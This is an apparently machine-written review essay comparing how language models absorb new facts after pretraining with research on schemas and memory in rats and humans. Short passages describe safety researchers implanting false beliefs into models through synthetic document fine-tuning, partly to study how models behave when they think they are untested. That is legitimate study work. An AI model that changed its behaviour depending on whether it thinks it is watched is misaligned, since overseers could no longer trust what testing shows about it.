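# Schema consistency and the risks of teaching language models facts after pretraining

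## What it means to teach a model a fact after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and its developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the network processes a vast body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Each batch of text slightly changes the network's weights, or parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. By the end of pretraining, the weights hold a great deal of factual knowledge, so the model can name the capital of France without being given a document to consult. Later stages turn this text predictor into an assistant and also teach it new facts, sometimes unintentionally.

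Psychologists call an organised body of knowledge a schema. Experiments on rats and people suggest that a learner takes in a new fact faster when it fits a relevant schema than when it fits nothing the learner knows. A schema-consistent fact is one that the learner does not yet know but that follows the patterns of what it already knows. In neural networks, learning one thing can also damage stored knowledge of another, an effect called interference. Whether a good fit protects a pretrained language model from interference is a fairly recent question, and it is difficult largely because "new" and "fit" are hard to define.

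### How facts get into the weights

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained copies of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, to the ordinary pretraining text. In one condition, they trained the model on the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each time, the probability it assigned to the correct words jumped, then fell as it trained on other text. A fact lasts when many such small gains add up to more than the model forgets in between. The gains were largest for the exact sentence, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences.

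They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more per encounter than a 1-billion-parameter one, but a model further along in pretraining gained no more than a less trained copy of itself. On a simple version of the schema idea, the more trained copy should have gained more, because it has more knowledge for a new fact to fit into. This is a weak test, though, because facts about a Martian government fit little of what any model knows.

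The order in which a model learns things also matters. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on artificial biographies, each giving a made-up person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal guesser who knows these proportions but nothing about any individual, before it learned which attributes belonged to which person. When the training population kept changing, new individuals also became easier to learn as training went on, which fits the schema idea better than the OLMo result does.

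During the plateau, the network was building its mechanism for recall. Zucchet and colleagues summarise earlier work that describes this mechanism roughly as follows. Attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, gather the parts of a name at its last token. Feed-forward layers, which transform each position separately, then act as a key-value store, with the representation of the name as the key and information about the person as the value. A late attention layer picks out the attribute that the sentence needs.

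Researchers call knowledge held this way parametric. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so larger models can hold more facts. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model keeps losing some facts as it gains others throughout pretraining. The store is also less like a database than the key-value picture suggests. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that different tasks draw on distinct sets of parameters for the same fact, and that a fact acquired on one task is often missing on another. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a similar failure, in which a model that learns "A is B" in fine-tuning does not thereby learn "B is A". Saying that a model knows a fact therefore means that it produces the fact when asked in a certain way.

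### Ways to supply a new fact

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) invented a town called Bergadena, combining the names Bergamo and Pasadena, and taught models that it is in Greece. A developer could teach a model this fact in four main ways.

Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model, usually on a small set of questions and answers or instructions. To teach a fact, an example would pair a question such as "Which country is Bergadena located in?" with the answer "Greece". Fine-tuning is the routine way to adapt a model, but when it is used to teach facts, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned them. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that a better score after fine-tuning may reflect practice with the answer format.

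Continued pretraining keeps the original next-token objective and trains the model on plain documents, such as a travel guide to Bergadena and a report on its harbour. Developers who adapt a model to a whole field such as medicine this way often use more than 100 billion tokens, and the method works poorly on a small collection, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) notes. One remedy is to have another model write more documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that are all consistent with a single implanted fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Anthropic has used the technique in experiments on making its Claude models behave better in test scenarios.

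Knowledge editing computes a targeted change to the weights for a fact in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Bergadena, country, Greece). Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its update over many parameters. Developers can constrain fine-tuning to limit the side effects, but the model then tends to learn the exact wording of the training examples. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With side effects held about equal, edited facts carried over to paraphrases much better than fine-tuned ones. Editing 500 facts took 40 to 70 minutes on one graphics processor.

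The last method doesn't change the weights, so it can't do lasting damage to the facts stored in them. The developer puts a sentence about Bergadena in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, or adds a search system that finds the right document and inserts it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this as a form of editing with frozen parameters.

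But a model treats a fact in its prompt differently from one stored in its weights. Slocum and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model false facts either in the prompt, by knowledge editing or by synthetic document fine-tuning. Prompted facts shaped the model's answers, but it often gave them up when someone challenged them. It mostly kept the facts it had learned from synthetic documents, except when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when their untrained model went along with a fact from the prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. This is useful in most settings, since a reader can check a cited source. They also decoded the model's intermediate layers into words just after it had processed the fact, and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken"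 among the top ten. The average count was 0.534 for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. Given these differences, results about prompts are a poor guide to what happens when the same sentence goes into the weights.

### Two words for error

A hallucination usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact. The fine-tuning experiments mostly use the word more narrowly, for a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before the training. That definition leaves open whether the fact is gone from the weights or is still there but the model can no longer recall it. Zucchet and colleagues use the word for overconfident guesses about people who were not in the model's training data, so hallucination rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

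The term "confabulation" comes from the study of human memory, where it means a false memory produced without intent to deceive. In models, it means filling a gap with plausible inventions. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to accept facts from its prompt, then gave it a made-up geological claim that mentioned a "Steinmann thermal compression effect". The model invented a discoverer named Hermann Steinmann, a date of 1909 for his theory, and a ten-year experiment that had supposedly confirmed it.

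### Four questions to ask of a new fact

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a pretrained model already knew a fact by asking it the same question with ten different sets of worked examples. This produced 170 answers per question, and a fact was classed as unknown only if none of them was right. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan, so that fact went into a middle category. About 36% of the facts were classed as unknown. The label seems reliable, since even after fine-tuning on other facts, models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. Bergadena doesn't need this test because it was constructed to be unknown to the model.

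A new fact is schema-consistent if it agrees with patterns the model has learned. Towns lie in countries, and people in Greek towns mostly speak Greek and pay in euros, so documents that describe Bergadena this way are schema-consistent. Documents that put it in Greece but say its inhabitants speak Finnish and pay in yen break the pattern, even though the model has learned nothing about Bergadena that they could contradict. The nearest thing to a scale of schema consistency is the one Slocum and colleagues used, which sorts false facts into four grades of plausibility, from events dated after the model's training data ends to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Only the first grade is free of conflict with the training data, so the scale mixes poor fit with contradiction.

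Whether a new fact contradicts what a model has already learned depends on the model as well as the fact. "Milan is in Greece" is a contradiction for any model that can place Milan in Italy. "Barack Obama was born in London" is a contradiction only if the model can name Honolulu as his birthplace; otherwise it is just new. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi et al., 2025) sorts incoming facts into familiar, novel and dissonant, and reports that simple classifiers could distinguish the three from a small model's internal activity.

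Finally, new facts differ in how closely the model's representation of their subject resembles those of subjects it already stores. The network represents a name as a vector, a long list of numbers, and researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Kaplan and colleagues compared invented names like Bergadena with random identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee. Before any fine-tuning, the invented names had an average similarity of 0.71 to real cities in the last layer, and the identifiers 0.45. Both kinds of subject were equally unknown to the model and the training was the same, yet learning the name-like ones did far more harm to known facts. The comparison isolates the effect of similarity unusually well, but not perfectly, because Loc_fcfb46ee also breaks the pattern of what towns are called.

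| Fact | Already known? | Fits known patterns? | Contradicts a known fact? | Subject represented like stored ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan is in Italy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bergadena is in Greece | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bergadena is in Greece and its people speak Finnish | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | No | Yes, apart from the name | No | Much less |
| Milan is in Greece | No | Yes, as a town in a country | Yes | Yes |

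Most studies vary one of these columns without controlling the others, so their results cannot simply be pooled. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but chose real facts that the model happened not to know. They argued that facts about invented subjects represent only a small part of new knowledge, because most new facts concern subjects the model has already seen, and that inventing an answer about a real subject might unintentionally overwrite old knowledge. They report that learning unknown facts made the model lose some known ones. Clemente and colleagues used invented people for their novel facts and report that adding them largely spares older knowledge. Neither finding refutes the other, because the studies used different kinds of fact, different models and different lengths of training.

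### Why the damage is easy to miss

The knowledge stored in a model's weights is limited to what its training text covered, and some of it is wrong, so developers update and correct models after pretraining. Safety researchers also implant falsehoods deliberately, for example to see how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. In all these cases, it is easy to check whether the model learned the new fact, but much harder to check whether its other knowledge changed, because nobody has a list of what it knew.

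Standard tests can miss the harm. After synthetic document fine-tuning on a single fact, Sutradhar and Roger's models scored within noise of the original on three common benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic, but they had lost much of the original's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured this ability by asking the models whether various things were real or fictional, then subtracting the average probability of "real" for invented things from the average for real ones, so a score of 1 means perfect discrimination.

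Gekhman and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers kept its instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. This protects old knowledge from new facts, but later training can still undo a correction. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning an edited model on unrelated tasks usually weakened the edits, so a correction that worked when first tested may no longer work after the next routine update.

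## How rats and people learn facts that fit what they know

A brain, like a language model that its developers keep updating, has to take in new facts without losing old ones. The best-known account of how mammals do this is the complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. According to this theory, a new experience is first stored in the hippocampus, a small curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, and the brain then gradually builds it into the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles perception, language and general knowledge.

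### Why the brain might keep two stores

The theory grew out of studies of amnesia. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, after surgeons had removed much of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue on both sides of his brain. He could hardly form new memories and had trouble remembering the weeks and months before the operation, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases, memory loss extends to 15 years or more before the damage, while in rats it covers days or weeks.

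In three animal studies that McClelland and colleagues reviewed, animals that lost the hippocampus did worse on what they had learned just before the loss than on what they had learned somewhat earlier. If memories simply faded with age, the newest would have been the strongest. The older memories had become less dependent on the hippocampus before it was lost, through a process researchers call consolidation.

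In the 1995 account, the neocortex stores knowledge in the connections between the same neurons that do the processing, and each experience changes many of these connections very slightly. A single experience changes them too little for recall of an arbitrary combination, such as which two unrelated words appeared together in a list. The hippocampus uses a compressed version of the activity in the neocortex. Few of its neurons are active at once, and each responds to a particular combination of features, so two similar events can produce quite different patterns. Its connections change by large amounts, and part of an event is later enough to recall the rest.

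Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated the theory in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* and gave two reasons why the neocortex has to learn slowly. First, each experience is only one sample of the world, and small changes let the network average over many samples and pick up what is typical. Second, the best setting for any one connection depends on all the others, so the signals that guide learning are weak and noisy until experience has organised the network.

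A network that made large, fast changes would risk catastrophic interference, because many pieces of knowledge share the same connections. Kumaran and colleagues illustrate this with an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole. The animal needs to learn to avoid the place without waiting for more encounters, but storing this one in the neocortex at once could disturb what the animal knows about less threatening animals. The hippocampus can record the encounter immediately. It would work poorly as the only memory system, though, because its capacity is limited and it keeps similar events apart, which obscures what they have in common.

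During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences. Each replay of an experience reactivates the matching activity in the neocortex and slightly changes the connections there. These replays are interleaved with other experiences, so the connections can adjust to suit old and new memories together. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who watched on television as Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon, during a family party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. Repeated reactivation can fix Armstrong's words in the neocortex, but the memory of where the person heard them fades if the party isn't reactivated along with the words each time.

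The evidence for replay comes mainly from rodents. Some hippocampal neurons fire only when a rat is in a particular place, so a run through a maze produces a characteristic sequence of firing. The same sequences recur about 20 times faster while the rat rests or sleeps, so one event can be replayed many times in a single sleep. These replays occur during bursts of activity, and disrupting the bursts impairs consolidation. Kumaran and colleagues leave open which older memories the brain mixes in with the new one.

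### One-trial learning in rats

In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) reported that a new memory could become independent of the hippocampus within two days if the rat already had a schema for it. They trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres square with six sand wells in the floor. At the start of a trial, the rat ate a flavoured pellet, such as banana, in a box at the side. More banana pellets were buried in one well, bacon pellets in another, and so on for six flavour–place pairs. The researchers mixed all six flavours into the sand so that the rats couldn't find the food by smell.

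Each session contained one trial per pair, with two days between sessions. The rats improved gradually and performed reliably above chance from the tenth session. Learning the whole set took about a month. The rats needed the hippocampus for this, since those that had lost it before training showed no improvement in 13 sessions.

Then the researchers closed two of the wells and opened two others nearby, each with a new flavour. Every rat had one rewarded trial with each new pair of flavour and well. A day later, the researchers gave the rats one of the new flavours as a cue, put no reward in any well and timed how long the rats dug in each. The rats dug mostly in the correct new well and avoided the other new one, so they had learned which flavour went where and were not just attracted to fresh sand. In an earlier one-trial task with different pairs every day, rats had steadily forgotten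 the pairs over 90 minutes.

Forty-eight hours after the training session, the researchers destroyed about 90% of the hippocampus in ten rats and gave eight others sham surgery. After recovery, both groups still dug in the right places for the old and new pairs. When the researchers introduced two further pairs, the sham-operated rats learned them in one trial and the lesioned rats did not. The rats therefore still needed the hippocampus to learn a new pair, but within two days they had a usable memory of that pair elsewhere, presumably in the neocortex.

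A separate batch of rats had their lesions either 3 hours or 48 hours after learning. Rats lesioned at 3 hours performed at chance on the new pairs, while those lesioned at 48 hours remembered them. The difference was large, but one group had only seven rats and the other only six.

To check whether the experienced rats had simply become good at this kind of task, the researchers moved them to another room with a new arena, landmarks and flavours. The sham-operated rats learned the six new pairs no faster than beginners had learned the original ones. In another experiment, nine rats trained in two rooms over the same period. In one room each flavour kept its place, and in the other the researchers reshuffled the pairings every two sessions. The rats became familiar with both rooms, but they learned new pairs in a single trial only in the room with stable pairings.

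A new fact "fits" here if the rat already has a map on which to place it. The rat can't work out where a new flavour will be from knowing where the banana pellets are, because the pairings are arbitrary. Rats had no map of the new arena and no stable map of the reshuffled room, so the experiments compared a fact that fits with a fact that has nothing to fit into. This comparison doesn't cover a fact that contradicts the map, such as banana moving to bacon's old well.

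### Changes in the cortex within hours

The lesion experiments couldn't show when the neocortex began to store the new pairs. Tse, Takeuchi and colleagues (2011) looked into this in *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex*. They trained rats on six pairs for several weeks and then gave each animal one last session in one of three conditions, with seven rats in each:

- six old pairs in the familiar arena;
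- four old pairs and two new ones in the familiar arena;
- six new pairs in a new arena.

Seven more rats stayed in their cages as a baseline. About 90 minutes after the start of the last two trials, the researchers killed the animals and counted the brain cells that contained the products of Arc and Zif268, two genes that become active when synapses change.

The rats with two new pairs remembered them, while the rats in the new arena learned little or nothing. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) reviews the counts. In the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex, Arc counts were higher after two new pairs in the familiar arena than after the old pairs or in the new arena. For Zif268, only the difference from the new arena was significant. Two new pairs in the familiar arena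 thus went with more change in the neocortex than six in the new one. But because the rats in the new arena hadn't learned their pairs, their low counts may reflect the failure to learn as much as the lack of a schema.

The drug experiments in the same study give more direct evidence. Alzforum's *Cortex Gets Into the Memory Game* reports that the researchers infused drugs into these cortical regions to block the receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. Blocking either AMPA or NMDA receptors stopped the rats from learning new pairs. Blocking AMPA receptors also stopped them from recalling old pairs. The NMDA result is more informative because rats can hardly add to a map they can't recall.

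These findings were hard to reconcile with the 1995 theory, which treated slow learning as an essential feature of the neocortex. Tse, Langston and colleagues concluded that this idea should be reconsidered, and the 2011 paper questioned the whole division into a fast hippocampal system and a slow cortical one. Richard Morris, who led the Edinburgh group behind both studies, asked why the brain would store the same information in two places at once.

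Much of the theory still holds. The schema took weeks to build, and the rats at first needed the hippocampus even for a pair that fit it. The 48 hours before the lesion also left time for sleep, when the neocortex may have received dozens of replays of a single trial. McClelland conceded that he and his co-authors had paid too little attention to fit. Their 1995 demonstration of catastrophic interference had used an item that conflicted with what a network knew, and his new simulations indicated that a network could learn fitting items quickly with little damage to its existing knowledge. By 2016, Kumaran and colleagues had made fast cortical learning of consistent information part of the theory.

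### Objections and later animal studies

Rudy and Sutherland objected that the toxin the researchers had used to make the lesions, which kills neurons by overexciting them, could also cause a temporary disturbance outside the hippocampus. This might interfere with cellular consolidation in the neocortex, the process that stabilises recently changed synapses. A lesion at 3 hours could then erase a memory already in the neocortex, whereas by 48 hours the memory would be stable enough to survive. In *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2008) called this unlikely given their original data, but proposed experiments that could settle the question.

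The objection concerns only the result at 3 hours. It doesn't affect the finding that rats without a hippocampus remembered pairs they had encountered once, two days before surgery. If Rudy and Sutherland were right, the neocortex would learn even faster than the Edinburgh group supposed.

Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) argue in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* that the premises of the standard accounts fail one after another. Their argument rests on the principle that when the neural basis of a memory changes, its content changes too. By that reasoning, a rat that digs in the correct well without its hippocampus may be using a different and perhaps cruder memory than the one it first formed, and measuring how long it digs can't show whether it is.

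Several later studies are relevant to the rat results, though not all are independent of them. *Brain region networks for the assimilation of new associative memory* re-analysed the 2011 rats across 12 brain regions. In the animals that had learned two new pairs, gene counts in the hippocampus and the midline neocortex were more strongly correlated across rats than in the other groups. Correlations across seven animals are fragile, and the analysis is not a replication because it used the same animals.

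In *The HexMaze*, Alonso, Bokeria and colleagues (2021) trained mice to find food in a large maze of gangways. Knowing the map sped up later learning, both within a session and from one session to the next. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* used a task closer to the original, with six flavours at the ends of six maze arms. It reports rapid learning of new pairs of flavour and location after 30 days of training.

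In the same study, the rats' score rose from about 18% to 56% in the first ten days, mainly because they learned general rules, such as not returning to an arm they had already visited on that trial. In tasks of this kind, a drop in errors therefore exaggerates how well a rat knows the pairs. The unrewarded digging tests in Edinburgh are less prone to this problem. Overall, the evidence that a schema speeds up learning in rodents looks fairly strong, but the evidence that it makes a memory independent of the hippocampus within two days still comes largely from the 2007 lesion experiments.

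### Congruent and incongruent material in people

Psychologists knew long before the rat experiments that people remember an obscure passage much better if they have a framework for understanding it. More recent experiments usually use pairs of items that either go together in everyday life (congruent pairs) or do not (incongruent pairs).

In *Schemas provide a scaffold for neocortical integration of new memories over time*, Audrain and McAndrews (2022) showed people objects against a background of one of two kitchens or one of two beaches. Some objects suited the scene and some did not. The participants later saw each object alone and had to say whether it had appeared in a kitchen or on a beach, and which one. The researchers tested 23 people after 10 minutes and 19 after three days.

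After 10 minutes, people chose the right kind of scene 12 percentage points more often for congruent pairs than for incongruent ones. After three days the gap was 32 points, because accuracy had fallen by about 12 points on congruent pairs and 32 on incongruent ones. Most of the three-day advantage therefore came from slower forgetting. Guessing could also raise scores on congruent pairs, since anyone who has forgotten where a kettle appeared will probably say "kitchen". Audrain and McAndrews found that growth in this bias couldn't explain how the quality of congruent memories changed over time, but a constant bias could still widen the gap at both delays.

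The congruent memories also lost detail. After three days, people more often remembered that an object had been in a kitchen but not which kitchen. Consistent with this, brain scans showed that activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, had grown more alike for congruent pairs from the same kind of scene, but not for incongruent pairs.

People whose hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex were more strongly coupled just after learning later had more memories that were coarse and congruent (r = 0.46). This is weak support for any mechanism, because the correlation comes from 17 people and a one-tailed test, and some correlations for other kinds of memory were similar in size.

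Better memory for material that fits what people know also doesn't show that the neocortex stored it sooner. Audrain and McAndrews themselves write that nobody has definitively demonstrated that schemas speed up consolidation in humans. The closest evidence comes from patients with hippocampal damage. Kumaran and colleagues describe a test in which patients and healthy people learned pairs of words, then had to supply the second word when given the first. The patients did worse overall, but both groups did better on pairs with a strong prior association, such as dog and cat.

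In *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations*, van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues (2013) note that the effect in people, too, varies with the kind of memory, the cue and perhaps the delay. Recognising a previously seen object requires different information from remembering what came with it, and a schema mostly supplies the second kind.

In April 2026, Reverberi, Dolfen and colleagues extended the work to movement, using an unusually well-matched control. In *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory*, they taught 60 people a repeating sequence of eight key presses. The next day, everyone practised a version with two keys swapped. Half the participants began at the familiar starting point, so 75% of the keys kept their original positions. The others began the same loop at a different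 point, so only 12.5% of the keys kept theirs.

So both groups made the same movements between keys, but the group with the familiar order performed better. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, the effect on response times for the new movements was close to the usual threshold for a large effect (Cohen's f = 0.38). The scans showed that the left primary motor cortex was specifically involved. The brain region that takes in a new item that fits a schema may therefore depend on the kind of knowledge the schema contains.

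### The medial prefrontal cortex and the SLIMM model

For facts and events, the most influential proposal is van Kesteren and colleagues' SLIMM model (schema-linked interactions between medial prefrontal and medial temporal regions). *To update or to create?* (Sekeres, Schomaker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. In this model, when new information matches a schema, the medial prefrontal cortex detects the match and inhibits the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. The neocortex then stores the information directly and faster than usual. When the match is poor, the resulting prediction error prompts the hippocampus to record the event in detail as a separate episode.

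Reverberi and colleagues cite some brain-scanning studies that fit the model well. In some of these, congruent material raised activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, while incongruent material engaged the hippocampus. In others, the two regions were less strongly connected when the material was congruent.

However, Audrain and McAndrews cite experiments in which coupling between the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus increased while people learned things related to their prior knowledge. The rat results are also a problem for the model, because the rats couldn't learn even a fitting pair without a hippocampus, and their hippocampal and cortical gene counts were most closely linked when they were learning such pairs. If the medial prefrontal cortex does inhibit the hippocampus, the inhibition must be partial or come after the first moments of learning. The evidence that the medial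 prefrontal cortex is involved in schemas is stronger than the evidence for the direction of its influence.

### When events that do not fit are remembered well

Under the SLIMM model, a good match with a schema helps memory by one route and a bad mismatch helps it by another. Memory should therefore be worst for events that neither fit a schema nor clash with it, and a graph of memory against congruency would be U-shaped.

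Sekeres and colleagues report an experiment by Bonasia and colleagues that supports the incongruent end of the curve. People watched film clips of ordinary events, such as a family having dinner, and of strange ones, such as a woman squeezing cheese. A week later they made many errors about the ordinary clips, often remembering a more standard version of the event, but they remembered the strange clips as accurately as before. The clips covered only the two ends of the range, so the experiment can't show whether memory is worse in the middle.

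This seems to contradict Audrain and McAndrews, whose participants forgot incongruent pairs much faster, but the tasks were quite different. Audrain and McAndrews showed many objects against the same four backgrounds, and a kettle on a beach is only mildly odd, whereas a film of someone squeezing cheese is memorable in itself. The tests also differed. A schema helps someone choose between "kitchen" and "beach", but it can mislead someone who has to recall what happened in a particular film.

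Sekeres and colleagues suggest that novelty is a matter of degree, with slight departures from expectation updating an existing schema and extreme ones starting a new one. This seems reasonable, but it will be hard to test without a way to measure how novel an event is before seeing how well people remember it. For teaching facts, the main point is that good memory for a surprising event does not imply that the neocortex has absorbed it quickly. On the SLIMM account, the hippocampus retains the memory.

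### New words

Learning a word is perhaps the closest human parallel to learning an isolated fact, because the link between a sound and its meaning is mostly arbitrary. Gaskell (2024) reviews this research in *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words*. In one experiment, he and his colleagues taught adults invented words such as "cathedruke". Soon afterwards, the adults could tell "cathedruke" from "cathedruce" almost perfectly. But a word that is fully part of someone's vocabulary also competes with similar words and slows their recognition. "Cathedruke" did not yet slow the adults' recognition of "cathedral", but it did when the researchers tested them again a week later.

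A later experiment found the effect after 12 hours that included a night's sleep, but not after 12 hours awake. This is roughly what the 1995 theory would predict, since it holds that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex integrates them more slowly. Gaskell warns against concluding that integration is complete after one night. He expects the largest change on the first night and smaller ones after that.

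A study by Sharon and colleagues seemed to show that people can learn new names without relying on the hippocampus. Patients with hippocampal amnesia saw an unfamiliar animal next to a familiar one, such as a zebra, and answered a question like "Is the numbat's tail pointed up?" They had to infer which animal was the numbat, much as young children do when they learn words. Psychologists call this fast mapping. A week later, the patients still did better than chance and not significantly worse than healthy people. They did poorly when the researchers had simply told them to remember a name.

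Gaskell calls this evidence preliminary and suggests that the familiar animal may have given the patients existing knowledge to attach the new word to. Other groups have since had little success reproducing fast mapping in adults, so it is a poor basis for claims about fast learning in the neocortex.

Prior knowledge plays a clearer role in another case he discusses. Amnesic patients repeatedly described abstract shapes to a familiar partner, and over the trials they shortened their descriptions to brief labels. For example, they came to call a shape that looked like a man lying against a tree "siesta man". The patients kept using these labels consistently for six months to two years, even though they had severe difficulty learning arbitrary new words.

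## How prior knowledge distorts memory

Prior knowledge helps people learn facts that fit it, but it can also lead them to remember things that fit it and never happened. The classic evidence comes from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who ran his first experiments between 1913 and 1916 and published them in *Remembering* (1932).

### Retelling an unfamiliar story

Bartlett's best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. A young man joins a war party, hears that he has been shot but feels nothing, and decides that his companions are ghosts. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Wagoner (2015) recounts in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that people in Cambridge read the tale twice, wrote it out about 15 minutes later, and wrote it out again at growing intervals, in one case after ten years.

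By the second retelling of "The War of the Ghosts", over half of Bartlett's participants had changed "canoes" to "boats". Hunting seals often became fishing. One participant decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story easier to follow. Bartlett also ran chains in which each person learned the story from the previous person's version. In one chain, the black thing that came out of the dying man's mouth became his soul, then his spirit, and then dropped out, leaving only his death.

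Bartlett printed selected retellings and used almost no statistics. Roediger and McDermott (1995) pointed out in *Creating False Memories* that nobody had managed to replicate his results with repeated retelling, and that people tested at short intervals recalled more of the story each time. Bergman and Roediger (1999) replicated his results in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, using delays of up to six months. People forgot much of the story, and a larger share of what they still recalled was distorted after longer delays.

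These distortions don't make memory generally unreliable. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) disputes that reading and notes that Bartlett recorded some impressively accurate recall. One of his twenty participants still recalled the story's proper names after ten years.

The processes that strengthen a memory may also distort it. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, played the same tale to 114 students and tested them 12 hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake. Some had also practised by writing the story down soon after hearing it. Students who had slept or practised remembered more of the story accurately than those who had done neither. They also added more events that the story only implies, such as the young man getting into the canoe. But the students who slept wrote about 29 statements on average,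 against 26 for those who stayed awake, so some of their extra inferences may reflect longer answers.

### Objects and words that were never there

In 1981 Brewer and Treyens left people to wait in what seemed to be a professor's office, for 35 seconds according to Knowt's study notes, *Brewer and Treyens*. They then asked the participants, in another room, what the office had contained. Macmillan's *False Memories of a Psychology Professor’s Office* reports that many people listed books, a telephone or a filing cabinet, none of which were in the room. Some of these answers may have been guesses.

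Guessing is a less likely explanation for errors with word lists. Roediger and McDermott read 36 students six lists of 12 words, with each list built around a word that it left out. One list began "table, sit, legs, seat" but did not include "chair". They told the students not to guess. The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard, but they also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. They wrote down other words they had not heard for only 14% of the lists.

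In a recognition test afterwards, the students accepted 84% of the missing words, compared with 86% of the words they had heard and only 2% of unrelated words. They were sure they had heard 58% of the missing words. In a second experiment with longer lists, false recall rose to 55%. The students also had to say whether they remembered hearing each word they accepted or merely knew that it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, they said they remembered hearing 72% of the missing words they accepted, the same proportion as for words they had heard.

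Roediger and McDermott chose lists that would produce this effect. James Deese, who devised the method in 1959, had found that false recall depended heavily on how readily the listed words brought the missing one to mind (a correlation of 0.87). His list for "butterfly" produced no false recall. Roediger and McDermott therefore favoured an explanation based on associations between words. They thought a list might also work as a simple schema, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

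### Confabulation after brain damage

Clinical confabulation is more dramatic. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* describes patients who recount, usually with conviction, events that never happened or that have no bearing on the present. Some act on these beliefs, for example by taking a train to a job they held when young. Clinicians sometimes call this "honest lying". Many researchers associate schemas with the medial prefrontal region, and confabulation is linked to damage in its lower part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, especially towards the back.

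Some evidence suggests that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage rely less on their schemas than healthy people do. Healthy people tend to remember a close-up picture as showing more of the scene than it did, because they fill in what probably lay beyond its edges. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) cites a finding that these patients do this less. *Scene processing following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (De Luca, McCormick and colleagues, 2019) mentions reports that such patients have trouble imagining fictitious scenes, although they seem able to describe particular scenes from their own lives.

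Stendardi, Reale and colleagues (2026) reason in *Contextual Modulation of Semantic Coherence in vmPFC Patients' Mental Constructions* that if the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) applies schemas when people construct an event in their minds, damage to it should make imagined events less coherent. On that view, confabulating patients have too little guidance from their schemas.

Another explanation is that the search for memories goes wrong. A healthy person who thinks of an old job also knows that it ended years ago. The patient at the railway station has recalled something real but failed to place it in time. By contrast, a student who "remembers" the word "chair" has schemas and associations that are working normally.

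### Spens and Burgess's model

The complementary learning systems theory implies that the neocortex can't reproduce an experience exactly. Memories there share connections, so recalling one always draws on others, as McClelland explains in *Memory as a Constructive Process*. Spens and Burgess built a working model of this idea that shows where false details might come from.

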